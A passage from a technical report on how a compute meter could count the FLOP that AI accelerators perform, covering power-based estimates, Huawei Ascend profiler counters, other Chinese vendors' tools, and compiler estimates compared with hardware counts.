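If Elbaz's assumption of proportionality were true, a compute meter could calculate FLOP from power draw. Suppose a chip draws 60 watts when idle and 600 watts when it performs 400 trillion FLOP/s. Each percentage point of utilization would then correspond to 5.4 watts and 4 trillion FLOP/s, or between three and four reference multiplications per second. If the chip drew 330 watts for an hour, it would have performed 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

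A change in clock speed alone can make the driver's utilization figure disproportionate to the work done. The power a chip uses for switching its circuits is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a chip can usually run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, this power falls with the cube of clock speed. At 80% of its top clock speed, the chip in the example would still perform 320 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of its peak, but its power above idle would drop to 0.8³, or 51%, of the maximum, and the driver would report 51% utilization.

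The formula is also likely to overstate utilization at times, because memory and network traffic use power without adding FLOP, and a program limited by memory speed may do relatively little arithmetic. The error can be large even for pure matrix work. The AMD MI250X that Schieffer and colleagues tested reached only 72% of its peak FLOP rate while drawing 541 of its permitted 560 watts. Gaudi's formula, with a 60-watt idle constant, would give 96%.

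Neither a power reading nor a count of busy cycles shows which number format is in use. Power also depends on the data, since circuits use energy when their values change. Multiplying a matrix of zeros takes as many FLOP as multiplying a matrix of random numbers but usually draws less power.

Power is more useful for setting an upper bound on the FLOP a chip performed. A meter could multiply the energy the chip used above idle by the most FLOP it can perform per joule. The result would be far too high for many jobs, but it could show that a chip had done too little work for a forbidden training run. The FLOP-per-joule figure would have to come from the most efficient clock speed and number format. In the example above, slowing the clock to 80% raises the FLOP per joule used above idle by 56%, so a bound based on full speed would be too low.

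Readings every five seconds could miss short peaks or happen to coincide with them. If the energy metric in the Prometheus exporter is a running total, a meter could avoid this problem by taking the difference between two readings.

The best argument for using power is that an inspector can measure it outside the chip, at the server's electricity supply, without trusting the driver or the user. The measurement covers the whole server, so the inspector would have to allow for fans, processors and idle chips. Idle chips can add substantially to the total if Gaudi 3 draws 192 watts at rest. Still, it is hard to run a large computation without drawing a lot of power.

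An external measurement would also provide an independent check on Gaudi 2's readings. An inspector can check Trainium's reported FLOP against its reported power, but Gaudi 2's driver calculates utilization from the power reading, so the two will agree even if the power reading is false.

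## Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

Huawei's main profiler for its Ascend chips reports the number of arithmetic operations the matrix unit performed, a count that Intel's Gaudi guides leave out. This field, cube_fops, is available for each operation in a program or at regular intervals for the whole chip. Huawei's field references give no formula for it, and they list fewer arithmetic readings for the newest chips than for older ones. These gaps matter most in China, where Huawei is now the main source of AI computing power.

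### Inside the Ascend core

An Ascend chip contains many AI Cores. Each has three compute units, according to Huawei's *Basic Architecture*. The *Cube* unit performs matrix operations. The *Vector* unit applies one operation, such as an addition, to many numbers at once. The *Scalar* unit works like a small processor that runs the program's control flow and sends instructions to the other units.

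Separate data movers carry numbers between the core's memories. A matrix multiplication goes through four steps:

1. A mover called MTE2 copies blocks of the two matrices from the chip's main memory into a buffer in the core, L1.
2. MTE1 moves smaller blocks into two buffers next to the Cube, one for the left matrix and one for the right.
3. The Cube multiplies the blocks and adds the products to a running total in a third buffer.
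4. FixPipe copies the finished result back to main memory and can convert its number format on the way.

The Scalar unit keeps a separate queue of instructions for each unit, and the queues run in parallel, so the Cube can multiply one block while the movers fetch the next. If the movers fall behind, the Cube is idle while the core is still running, so the reading for core activity can be much higher than the reading for Cube activity.

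Huawei's profiler documentation mostly uses product names instead of chip names. The older "Atlas training products" have the Cube and Vector units on the same core. The Atlas A2 and A3 products put them on separate cores, as Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* explains. For these products, the profiler prefixes readings from Cube cores with aic and those from Vector cores with aiv.

Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes a newer design with two Vector cores for each Cube core and added hardware for SIMT programs. This matches Lockwood's description, in *Ascend 910*, of the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 generation. The Atlas 350 accelerator card probably belongs to the same generation. The 351x design added a direct path from the Cube's output to a Vector core's buffer, and the Atlas 350 is the only product for which the profiler reports data going from FixPipe to that buffer.

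### Four tools built on CANN

CANN is Huawei's software platform for running programs on Ascend chips. Four tools built on it are relevant here:

- npu-smi is a command-line tool for administrators. It prints temperature, power draw, memory use and an AI Core percentage, so it counts as telemetry.
- msprof profiles a whole program, or a whole chip, and can read the performance counters.
- msopprof, which users start with the command msprof op, examines individual kernels in more detail.
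- The PyTorch profiler for Ascend records the operations that a PyTorch program calls and can attach a FLOP figure to them.

msprof comes with the CANN Toolkit, according to Huawei's *MindStudio Profiler* (2025). A user puts the command in front of the program's normal start command, and msprof writes a timeline and several tables. The most useful table for a compute meter is op_summary, which has a row for each *operator*, Huawei's word for a single operation such as a matrix multiplication.

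### Mostly ratios, and two operation counts

The --aic-metrics option selects the group of metrics whose counter readings appear in op_summary. Huawei's *Profile Data File Reference* defines the fields in each group. The table lists the fields that concern arithmetic.

| Field | Metric group | Kind of figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| mac_ratio | PipeUtilization | cycle ratio | cycles spent on Cube instructions ÷ total cycles |
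| vec_ratio | PipeUtilization | cycle ratio | the same for Vector instructions |
| cube_utilization | PipeUtilization | cycle ratio | total cycles ÷ (clock × cores × task duration) |
| mac_fp16_ratio, mac_int8_ratio | ArithmeticUtilization | cycle ratios | Cube cycles in one number format ÷ total cycles |
| cube_fops | ArithmeticUtilization | operation count | floating-point operations of the Cube |
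| vector_fops | ArithmeticUtilization | operation count | floating-point operations of the Vector unit |
| total_cycles | none, appears with any group | cycle count | execution cycles, added up over all cores |

The remaining groups cover memory bandwidth, cache hits and conflicts between units, but not operation counts. PipeUtilization is the default, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets mac_ratio but not cube_fops. At the lowest level of detail, msprof leaves out the counter readings.

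The name cube_utilization is misleading because the formula doesn't measure what the Cube did, even though Huawei describes the field as a check on whether the Cube's operations per unit of time reach the theoretical limit. Suppose a task occupies 36 cores for a full millisecond at 1.7 GHz, and the Cubes spend 60% of that time waiting for data. Each core runs for 1.7 million cycles, so total_cycles and the denominator are both 61.2 million, and cube_utilization is 100%. The mac_ratio for the same task is 40%. cube_utilization is therefore closer to a duty cycle, although it accounts for cores that the task doesn't use.

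Huawei defines cube_fops only as the floating-point operations "of the Cube type" and suggests using it to measure a model's complexity. It gives no unit and does not explain whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, so the reading for the reference multiplication could be 2³⁹ or 2⁴⁰. It is also unclear whether 8-bit integer operations count, and whether the profiler takes the number from an operation counter or calculates it from Cube cycles. Profiling a few multiplications of known size and format would settle most of these questions, and code that Huawei has published may settle the rest.

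### The reference multiplication in 2²⁷ Cube cycles

On the 351x design, the Cube multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks of FP16 numbers in one cycle, which is 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 MACs, or 8,192 FLOP. Each side of the matrices in the reference multiplication divides into 512 blocks of 16, so the job takes 512³ = 2²⁷ block multiplications. If bf16 runs at the same rate as FP16, the job would take about 134 million Cube cycles in total, or about 3.7 million per core on a chip with 36 Cube cores.

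For 8-bit integers, the Cube multiplies a 16 × 32 block by a 32 × 16 block in one cycle. This is twice as much work, so a multiplication of the same size would take 2²⁶ cycles.

Huawei's architecture pages are less exact about older chips. Huawei uses the Atlas A2 as its example and states that the Cube multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks "in each execution", which may not mean each cycle. The page on version 220x, which covers the A2 and A3, doesn't give a rate.

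The chips' peak throughput offers a rough check. The first three peaks below come from slides by Tarasov (2026) and are presumably for FP16. The Ascend 950 peak is half of the 1,000 trillion FLOP/s that Lockwood lists for FP8.

| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Cube cycles per second, at 8,192 FLOP per cycle | Reference multiplication at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, 2019 | 256 | 31 billion | 4.3 ms |
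| Ascend 910, 2022 version | 320 | 39 billion | 3.4 ms |
| Ascend 910, 2024 version | 800 | 98 billion | 1.4 ms |
| Ascend 950, 2026 | 500 | 61 billion | 2.2 ms |

The number of Cube cores times the clock speed should equal the value in the third column. The first Ascend 910 had 32 cores, so its peak implies a clock just under 1 GHz, which fits. With 24 cores, the 2022 version would need to run at 1.63 GHz. Anyone with the chip can check this, since msopprof reports both the rated clock and the number of cores a kernel used.

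The calculation also suggests a per-core FP8 rate for the Ascend 950, which Huawei doesn't publish. Lockwood counts 36 Cube cores. If each core processes FP8 as fast as int8, at 16,384 FLOP per cycle, the chip needs a clock of 1.7 GHz to reach its peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. If FP8 were no faster than FP16, the clock would have to be 3.4 GHz, which is implausibly high for a chip of this kind.

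Small blocks also keep padding low. A 5,000 × 5,000 multiplication needs 313 blocks of 16 on each side, which pads each side to 5,008. Counting every Cube cycle at its full 8,192 FLOP would overstate the work by about 0.5%, compared with about 5% for the same multiplication on a TPU with 128 × 128 arrays.

### Turning a cycle ratio into FLOP

A mac_ratio of 50% does not determine a number of operations. To get one, a meter would have to calculate:

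FLOP = mac_ratio × total cycles × FLOP per Cube cycle

If the reading includes total_cycles, the meter needs only the number format. If the reading gives only the ratio, the meter must estimate total cycles as clock × time × number of cores. The table shows the result for one second of work on 36 Cube cores at a mac_ratio of 50%.

| Clock | Number format | Operations, trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 GHz | FP16 | 251 |
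| 1.7 GHz | int8 | 501 |
| 1.2 GHz | FP16 | 177 |

msprof can record the clock on a timeline track called AI Core Freq. The clock may fall when the chip gets too hot or when it has no work, and Huawei warns that the software notices a change up to 1 millisecond late. That is nearly half the duration of the reference multiplication on an Ascend 950. Over a long job with few clock changes, the error would be negligible. Huawei also advises against relying on the field aicore_time, a calculated duration, when the clock has changed. A count of cycles does not have this problem.

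The number format is harder to establish. ArithmeticUtilization has separate ratios for FP16 and int8, but the documentation doesn't specify which ratio includes bf16, a standard training format. Msprof may well count bf16 with FP16, since both are 16-bit formats.

msopprof adds a further puzzle. Huawei's *PipeUtilization (Percentages of Time Taken by Compute Units and MTEs)*, from CANN 8.5.0, defines its aic_cube_ratio as the share of cycles spent on Cube instructions "(fp16 and s16)". Read literally, the ratio would exclude bf16 and stay at zero during the reference multiplication. But s16 means 16-bit integers, and these are not among the formats that Huawei lists for the Cube in the 351x design. The note in brackets is probably a mistake or a leftover, and a meter's designer would have to test the field before using it.

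### One row per task, or a hundred samples a second

msprof has two ways of collecting counter readings. In task-based mode, it records them for every task the chip executes. In sample-based mode, it collects them at a fixed interval, by default 100 times a second and at the slowest once a second, according to Huawei's *Collecting Ascend AI Processor System Data*.

Task-based collection gives each reading along with the operator's name, the sizes and data types of its inputs, and the number of cores. An inspector could recalculate 2MNK for each matrix multiplication from the recorded sizes and compare it with cube_fops. Adding up the rows would give a total for the program, but with some traps:

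- When an operator runs for too long, its metrics may become inaccurate, and msprof replaces them with "N/A". Huawei doesn't specify how long is too long. A meter that skipped these rows would undercount, and a user could try to exploit this by merging many operations into one very long kernel.
- On the Atlas A2 and A3, CANN converts some large matrix multiplications into a mixed type that uses both Cube and Vector cores. Their task type then changes from AI_Core to MIX_AIC, so a meter that added up only the AI_Core rows would miss them.

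The reference multiplication may be one of the converted cases. CANN converts a job when the inner axis is longer than 1,000, the theoretical Cube time is above 50 microseconds, and the inner axis is not aligned to 516 bytes. The first two conditions clearly hold. The third also holds as printed, because a row of 8,192 bf16 numbers takes 16,384 bytes, which is a multiple of 512 but not of 516. However, alignment to 516 bytes would be very unusual, so the figure is probably a misprint for 512, in which case CANN would not convert the job. Huawei's *op_summary (Operator Details)*, an earlier version of the field list from MindStudio 8.3.0, also has 516.

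Sample-based collection is closer to what a compute meter needs. An administrator can run msprof without starting any user program, choose which chips to monitor and set a duration of up to 30 days. msprof records what those chips do, whoever is using them. The guide to this mode covers older Atlas products. For CANN 9.0.0, Huawei's *ai_core_utilization (AI Core Instruction Proportion)* lists the sampled fields, with notes on the A2, the A3 and the Atlas 350. The list includes cube_fops, without naming any product that lacks it.

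It is less clear whether the samples cover all the work. Adding them up gives the true total if each sample contains the operations since the previous one, but the sum would be far too low if each covers only a brief moment, as with TensorCore utilization on TPUs. Running a thousand reference multiplications on an Ascend 950 would test this. The run would take at least 2.2 seconds, or about 220 samples, and if the samples cover all the work, their cube_fops values should add up to a thousand times the reading for one multiplication.

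If the counters keep adding between samples, the meter could run at the slowest rate and lose nothing. Recording eight 8-byte values from each of 36 cores produces about 20 gigabytes a day per chip at 100 samples a second, and 0.2 gigabytes at one sample a second.

Interpreting the sampled ratios also depends on whether their "total cycles" include idle time. msprof reports a separate utilization percentage for each core, which is the share of the sampling period in which the core was executing a task. If the total cycles in mac_ratio are only the cycles in which the core was executing, a meter has to multiply mac_ratio by utilization to get Cube activity over the whole period. For example, a core that runs for half the period and keeps its Cube busy for 80% of that time has a Cube activity of 40%. If total cycles already include idle time, multiplying would count that time twice. cube_fops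 doesn't depend on how total cycles are defined.

### Registers known only by number

Instead of using a metric group, users can also select up to eight performance counters by number, with a setting such as Custom:0x49,0x8,0x15. The permitted numbers run from 0x1 to 0x6E, which makes 110 possible counters. Huawei does not list the events that these numbers refer to.

An outsider could identify some of the registers by experiment. Reading all 110, eight at a time, takes 14 runs of the same program. If the program is the reference multiplication, a register that counts Cube cycles should rise by about 2²⁷ over all cores, and one that counts FLOP by 2⁴⁰. Repeating the runs with int8 inputs would show which registers depend on the number format. The work would have to be repeated for each new chip design, because the same register number may have a different meaning there.

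### Why msopprof is not a meter

msopprof gives more detail than msprof, including the number of Cube instructions. It obtains this detail by running the same kernel several times and reading different counters each time, as Huawei's *MindStudio Ops Profiler Architecture Design Specifications* explains. Before each repetition, the tool restores the chip's memory to its earlier state. It also runs the kernel a few extra times beforehand to bring the clock up to speed, five by default.

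Like AMD's kernel replay, this method multiplies the work the chip has to do. msopprof is also built for short sessions. By default it profiles only the first kernel a program launches, and it accepts at most 5,000. Huawei's *msOpProf Mode User Guide* recommends finishing within five minutes and warns against running more than one collection on a device at once.

An inspector could still use msopprof for calibration by profiling a few known kernels, learning how cube_fops relates to the mathematical FLOP count, and applying the result to readings from msprof. The inspector would first have to add up msopprof's readings, which are listed separately for each core.

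### FLOP formulas in the PyTorch profiler

With the with_flops option, the PyTorch profiler for Ascend calculates operation counts without using a counter in the chip. For each call to a supported operator, it applies a formula to the sizes of the inputs. Huawei's *operator_mfu* lists the formulas. Matrix multiplication counts as 2MKN, so the reference multiplication gives exactly 2⁴⁰. For attention, the profiler counts the two central matrix multiplications but not the softmax step between them.

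This is Huawei's clearest documentation of any FLOP figure on Ascend. It has enough detail for an outsider to predict the result, including that a multiply-add counts as two operations. But the result is a static estimate that covers only the listed operators, and operators without a formula add nothing to the total.

The list contains no separate operators for the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of training FLOP. PyTorch normally starts the backward pass automatically, so if the profiler counts only the operators that a program calls directly, it may miss this pass. Running one training step on a single-layer model would show whether the count is complete.

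A second possible error arises when an operator launches several kernels. Huawei's analysis tool calculates each kernel's MFU from the operator's FLOP count divided by that kernel's duration. If an operator launches two kernels, both output rows may include its full FLOP count, and adding those counts would count the work twice.

### What changes with the Ascend 950

Number formats matter more on the Ascend 950. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists FP8, Huawei's own 8-bit format HiF8, and the 4-bit MXFP4 among the chip's formats. It gives a peak of 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in MXFP4, twice the FP8 peak and presumably four times the FP16 one. Huawei's architecture page for the 351x design includes FP8 and HiF8 among the Cube formats, but no 4-bit format. The page is probably incomplete, because Huawei's *C API*, a set of Chinese release notes for the related 3510 series,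 lists new 4-bit types for a function that moves data.

The profilers do not yet fully cover these formats. The table compares the readings Huawei documents for msprof with those in its *msopprof Profile Data*. The last field list in that document includes SIMT readings, so the list seems to describe the Ascend 950.

| Reading | Atlas A2 and A3 | Atlas 350 or Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube operations, msprof | yes | yes |
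| Vector operations, msprof | yes | no |
| Vector cycles by format, msprof | yes | no |
| Cube cycles by format, msprof | FP16, int8 | FP16, int8 |
| Cube operations, msopprof | yes | not listed |
| Cube cycles by format, msopprof | FP16, int8 | all floating-point formats together, all integer formats together |
| Cube instructions, msopprof | yes | yes |

Cube cycles are therefore a poor basis for counting FLOP on the newest chips. A floating-point cycle could represent 8,192 FLOP in FP16, probably 16,384 in FP8 and perhaps 32,768 in MXFP4, and msopprof combines all these formats in one ratio. msprof has two format ratios, but neither obviously covers FP8. The instruction count is no substitute, because Huawei's field list doesn't define how much work one Cube instruction does.

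This makes msprof's cube_fops the most important reading on the Atlas 350 and the one that most needs testing. If the profiler calculates it from FP16 and int8 cycles alone, it could count FP8 work at the wrong rate or not at all. Running one multiplication in each format would be enough to check this.

Losing the Vector count is less serious. A Vector unit in the 351x design processes 256 bytes per cycle, or 128 FP16 numbers. If it can do a multiply-add on each, two Vector cores perform 512 FLOP per cycle, about 6% of what their Cube core does. This low throughput limits how much matrix arithmetic a user could hide from a count of matrix operations by running it on the Vector cores, as on AMD's MI355X.

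### Published code instead of published definitions

AMD's documentation is better than Huawei's on the most important point, because it states the unit of its matrix counters. An outsider can therefore predict their readings, which is impossible for Huawei's cube_fops. Most of Huawei's field references and architecture pages are in English, but some material is only in Chinese, including the C API release notes and the entry page of *MindStudio Profiler Tools*.

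Huawei has partly made up for this by publishing source code. It released the msprof project on 30 December 2025, and Huawei's *MindStudio Ops Profiler* (2025) declared msopprof "fully open-source" a day later. According to the design document, msopprof's PmuCalculator component contains the formulas that turn raw counter values into metrics. Someone who reads the code could probably find out how the tool calculates cube_fops on the A2 and A3, and which register numbers it uses.

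Source code shows how the software uses a register but not which events increment it. The design document requires data collection to follow "the chip manual", but Huawei's profiler guides do not reproduce the manual's event definitions. A formula that multiplies an unnamed register by a constant is less informative than even AMD's terse descriptions.

It is also unclear how much of msprof is open. The directory list in Huawei's *Developer Guide* describes in detail the code that parses recorded data, but names no directory for the code that collects it. Building the tool requires an installed copy of CANN, which may supply the collection code. Huawei's *MindStudio Profiler Tools Interface* describes msPTI, a profiling library with C and Python versions for developers who want to write their own collector.

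The division between collecting and parsing could help a compute meter. msprof saves each chip's raw data in its own folder, which Huawei tells users they can ignore. An inspector could process the raw files with a trusted copy of the parser, so a user would gain nothing by altering the formulas on their own machine. This would not protect against changes made during collection. For example, msopprof intercepts calls inside the user's program, where the user has a good chance of interfering with it.

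### Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX

Four smaller Chinese vendors also sell data center accelerators, each with its own software. Their tools resemble ones developers already know, because the companies want existing programs to be easy to move to their chips. The table shows the main tools as of 2025.

| Vendor | Software platform | Telemetry command | Profilers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
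| Hygon | DTK | hy-smi | hipprof | AMD |
| Moore Threads | MUSA | mthreads-gmi | Moore Perf System, Moore Perf Compute | Nvidia |
| MetaX | MXMACA | mx-smi | mcTracer, mcProfiler | Nvidia |
| Cambricon | Neuware | cnmon | CNPerf | its own design |

Among the Chinese accelerators, Hygon's, which it calls DCUs, are the most similar to AMD's. They run programs written in HIP, AMD's programming language for GPUs, and Hygon's DTK software derives from AMD's ROCm. A developer who knows AMD's tools will recognize most of the commands. The counters may still differ, because AMD's unit of 512 FLOP is specific to its own matrix instructions, and Hygon's hardware may use different ones. Running the reference multiplication would show whether any Hygon counter rises by 2³¹, as AMD's bf16 counter should.

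Moore Threads and MetaX make SIMT chips and have modeled their platforms on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. Like Nvidia, both have one profiling tool that records a timeline of the whole program and another that uses hardware counters to examine single kernels. If these counters resemble Nvidia's, converting their readings into FLOP is likely to be just as difficult.

Cambricon's chips are more like Huawei's. Software explicitly moves data into small memories next to the arithmetic units, and developers write kernels in Cambricon's own language, BANG C. Cambricon supplies the CNPerf profiler and a library, CNPAPI, that lets other programs collect traces and counter readings.

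All four telemetry commands report a utilization percentage, along with power, temperature and memory use. Software layers that span several Chinese vendors can collect these percentages in one place, but none of the percentages is a count of operations, and their definitions may differ even when their names are similar. Intel, for example, changed its definition of utilization on Gaudi from one based on busy time to one based on power.

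The public documentation is mostly in Chinese, and some of it is available only to registered developers. Nobody seems to have published a test of these vendors' counters like Schieffer and colleagues' test of AMD's MI250X. Until someone does, anyone measuring compute could treat the reported percentages as rough signs of activity and use chip-hours times peak throughput as an upper bound on the FLOP.

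## Compiler estimates compared with operations counted at run time

A compiler can usually work out a program's FLOP count before it runs, because most of the matrix sizes are known at compile time. AWS's model_flops and XProf's FLOP rates for TPUs come from compilers, and Huawei's PyTorch profiler applies similar formulas. These static estimates are exact for some programs but far too low, or even zero, for others.

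### How XLA counts a program's operations

XLA represents a program as a graph of HLO operations and records the dimensions and number format of each operation's inputs. Its HloCostAnalysis component calculates a FLOP count for every operation, according to OpenXLA's *HLO Passes*. In *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, XLA developer thomasjoerg explains that the component goes through the graph and adds up the operations' costs. JAX can return the total for a compiled program before it runs.

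For a matrix multiplication, the analysis uses only the three dimensions, because the number of multiply-adds is the same however the chip divides up the work. The reference multiplication takes 2⁴⁰ FLOP.

An elementwise operation applies the same calculation to each number separately. Adding two 8192 × 8192 matrices takes one addition per position, or 2²⁶ FLOP (about 67 million). That is 0.006% of the reference multiplication, so errors in elementwise counts rarely matter for AI models.

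A *fused* operation combines several steps in one kernel, so intermediate results do not have to pass through the chip's main memory. Its operation count is the sum of the counts for each step, so if XLA fuses the multiplication with an addition to the result, the total is 2⁴⁰ + 2²⁶.

Fusion can also make the chip repeat work. Suppose a program scales one input matrix before multiplying it, and the compiler fuses the scaling into the multiplication. If the kernel cuts the output into tiles 128 columns wide, 64 tiles use the same scaled numbers. If the scaling is repeated for each tile, it takes 2³² FLOP instead of 2²⁶, which is 0.4% of the FLOP in the multiplication. thomasjoerg notes that larger tiles reduce such repetition.

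Loops are harder to count, and the result can depend on how the programmer writes them. JAX compiles an ordinary Python loop into one copy of the body for each repetition. A loop written with JAX's scan function becomes a single While operation, according to notes in JAX's source code, so its body appears in the graph only once.

OpenXLA's overview of the analysis does not explain how it counts a While operation. If the analysis counts the loop body only once, it could greatly underestimate the total. For a model with 64 identical layers, each the size of one reference multiplication, the estimate should be 2⁴⁶ FLOP when the layers are written as a Python loop but would be 2⁴⁰ with scan, too low by a factor of 64. Anyone with JAX can test this by compiling both versions and comparing the totals.

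Some loops have no fixed number of repetitions. A program that generates text may stop after 200 tokens although its limit is 1,000. An estimate that counts the loop body once would be too low by a factor of 200, and one that assumes all 1,000 repetitions would be too high by a factor of five.

The count also depends on the stage of compilation at which it is taken. XLA has several hundred *passes*, or steps that rewrite the graph. One removes operations whose results the program never uses, another adds recomputation to save memory, and a third splits the program across cores. If XLA splits the reference multiplication evenly over eight cores, the count for one core's program is 2³⁷, which is an eighth of the total and could be mistaken for the count for the whole job.

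### PyTorch's formulas

PyTorch, the framework in which developers write many AI models, can estimate FLOP without a compiler. Its profiler has the same with_flops option as Huawei's version for Ascend and also relies on a formula for each supported operator. One user tested the option in PyTorch 2.5.1 with 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and posted the results as *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*:

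| Operator | Recorded FLOP |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2 billion |
| Addition, multiplication by element | 1 million each |
| Division, square root, exponential, tanh, sigmoid | 0 |

The user was disappointed that the profiler reported zero FLOPs for some operators, and puzzled that it counted additions at all, since PyTorch's description of the option mentions only matrix multiplication and 2D convolution. The zeros are a minor problem for measuring total compute. If the profiler had counted one FLOP per number for each of the nine operators it reported as zero in the test, it would have added 9 million to a total of 2 billion, or less than half a percent.

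PyTorch has a separate FLOP counter that uses a registered formula for each supported operator. It gives a multiplication with scaled low-precision inputs, such as FP8, the same count as any other multiplication of that size. It leaves out the addition of a *bias*, a constant that many layers add to their results.

A mismatch in units can cause a larger error than any of these omissions. In the forum thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a developer pointed out that an early PyTorch counter was reporting multiply-adds (MACs), and doubling its figures brought them into line with XLA's. Some tools still count this way on purpose. Flopscope, which AIcrowd's *flop counting model* describes, treats a multiply-add as one operation and would give 2³⁹ for the reference multiplication. Anyone who adds up estimates from several tools has to check first that they use the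 same unit.

### Routing, recomputation and padding

A compiler needs fixed dimensions, but some models decide at run time how much arithmetic each part will do. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The compiler cannot know how many tokens each expert will receive. One solution is to reserve space for more tokens than an expert is likely to get and fill the unused rows with zeros, which wastes FLOP, as MaxText's *Optimizing with Pallas kernels* explains. (MaxText is a JAX codebase for training language models.)

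For example, suppose 8,192 tokens each go to one of eight experts, and the program reserves 2,048 rows per expert. The compiler counts the arithmetic for all 16,384 rows, which is twice the useful amount. A hardware counter would give the same count, because the chip also multiplies the zeros in the unused rows. MaxText instead uses a custom kernel that processes only the tokens each expert has received. An estimate based on the reserved rows would then be twice the arithmetic the chip performed.

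yobx's *Computation Cost Inference* describes another approach, an estimator for models in the common ONNX file format that leaves the unknown dimension in the formula as a variable. If an expert multiplies M tokens by an 8192 × 8192 matrix, the estimate is 2 × M × 8192², and a meter can fill in M from the number of tokens that arrived. The estimator also returns "None" for operators it does not cover, which is safer than returning zero because a zero could be added to the total without showing that an operator was missed.

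Estimates based on the model's mathematics leave out recomputation, so they are lower than the number of FLOP executed. Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter video model trained on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The training software reported 26% MFU, while hardware counters indicated 34%. The software's formula had ignored a repeated forward pass, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. A compiler count can also include recomputation if XLA's analysis runs after the compiler pass that adds it.

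Padding also makes estimates lower than the executed count, and it affects small layers most. If a layer has 40 output channels and the chip's kernel uses tiles 64 wide, the chip does the arithmetic for all 64, which is 60% more than the formula predicts.

For some large multiplications, a better formula can predict the padding almost exactly. Many of Nvidia's own matrix kernels have names that include their tile size and how they group their tiles. Pedersen and colleagues used this information to predict the FLOP that the hardware would execute, and in every case they tested, the prediction was within 1,000 FLOP of the measured count. One such kernel has tiles of 256 × 160, so it would need 52 tiles to cover the reference multiplication's 8,192 columns and would process 8,320 columns. The predicted count is 1.6%, or about 17 billion FLOP, above 2⁴⁰.

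The calculation requires knowing which kernel the software library selects at run time. The kernel names in Nvidia's other two families contain too little information for an exact prediction.

### Pallas kernels and figures from the programmer

The most serious gap concerns handwritten kernels. In JAX, developers write them with an extension called Pallas, and the compiler treats each kernel as a *custom call*, a block whose contents it does not analyze. OpenXLA warns in its guide to custom calls, which covers XProf 2.24.0 and later, that XLA has no cost model for them on TPUs. XProf's roofline and overview commands then report 0.0 GFLOP/s and 0.0% MXU utilization, even while the kernel is running. AWS's MFU has the same fault with NKI kernels.

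OpenXLA's own example shows how much arithmetic XProf can omit. It runs a Pallas attention kernel ten times on data of size 8 × 4096 × 128. If these dimensions are the number of attention heads, the number of tokens and the length of each vector, and every token attends to every other, the two matrix multiplications take 2³⁶ FLOP per run. XProf would report none of the about 690 billion FLOP in the ten runs.

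The 0.0% also suggests that the MXU figure depends on the compiler, at least in this case. According to OpenXLA's description of the overview page, MXU utilization comes from hardware counters, but a counter would have registered the kernel's matrix instructions even without a compiler cost model.

A programmer may be able to fill the gap with cost_estimate, an optional argument to pallas_call, a function that launches Pallas kernels. JAX's documentation gives the argument's type but does not explain what it should contain, which tools use it, or whether anything checks its accuracy. The default is None, so a kernel has no declared estimate unless the programmer supplies one.

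If XProf used the declared cost, its readings would be a poor basis for a compute meter, because a developer could declare a low figure for a kernel that does most of a model's arithmetic. A tester could check whether it does by writing the reference multiplication in Pallas, declaring a cost of one FLOP, and seeing what XProf reports.

XProf can also list the low-level instructions inside a custom kernel, which might allow an independent estimate. For the attention example on a TPU v6e, it reports about 103,000 instructions. But one of the listings omits the bodies of inner loops, where a matrix kernel usually performs most of its operations. The instruction total also does not show how often each loop runs.

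### How far estimates differ from measured counts

*Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small Nvidia devices, compares the two kinds of count most directly. Its tool, also called Pagoda, estimates FLOP from a model's layers. The small devices do not support all the necessary counters, so the study made the comparison on an RTX 3090 workstation GPU with Nvidia's Nsight Compute profiler. It covered five trained models, each run on 20 batches of data.

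| Model | Static estimate, billion FLOP | Measured, billion FLOP | Static relative to measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 526.63 | 579.89 | −9% |
| MobileNet v3 (images) | 29.31 | 46.44 | −37% |
| YOLO-v8n (object detection) | 565.75 | 545.09 | +4% |
| LSTM (next word) | 0.75 | 0.80 | −6% |
| BERT Large (questions) | 5,064.72 | 5,835.23 | −13% |

The estimate is too low for four of the five models, as expected from a formula that leaves out padding. MobileNet has many layers with few channels, while Nvidia's software used tiles of 64 or 128. Changing one layer's channel count to a multiple of the tile size reduced the error to less than 6%, which is good evidence that padding caused most of the gap.

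The measured column could also contain errors. *Pagoda* converts readings for matrix instructions into FLOP by multiplying them by 2,048, which would give the wrong count for a model that used matrix instructions of another size.

*AIPerf* (2020) found a similar difference for training. It counted the FLOP needed to train ResNet-50 for one pass through a standard image collection. A formula gave 2.95 × 10¹⁶, about 5% lower than the 3.12 × 10¹⁶ from Nvidia's profiler of the time. Most of the gap came from the backward pass. A third method, the static profiler in Google's TensorFlow framework, agreed closely on the forward pass but gave no figure for the backward pass.

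In large production jobs, the errors are bigger and can be in either direction. Across all 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the correlation between the software's MFU and the estimate from hardware counters was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78, the figure they emphasize, after they excluded 82 jobs affected by two faulty formulas.

One of these formulas produced the 54.27% MFU mentioned earlier. The model reduced each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the formula assumed 2,048. Correcting this lowered MFU to 18.45%, below the counters' 25.58%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The other formula counted every layer of a hybrid model as if it contained attention and a dense network, and gave 24.51%, compared with 15.56% from the counters. After a correction, the formula and the counters agreed to within about one percentage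 point on later runs of a similar model.

Mean MFU over the 608 jobs was 25.1% and the counters' mean was 25.0%, because overestimates and underestimates happened to cancel. On a typical job, the two measurements differed by 6.2 percentage points. A regulator who checked only a fleet's average would have found nothing wrong, and could not rely on errors cancelling in the same way for one large training run.

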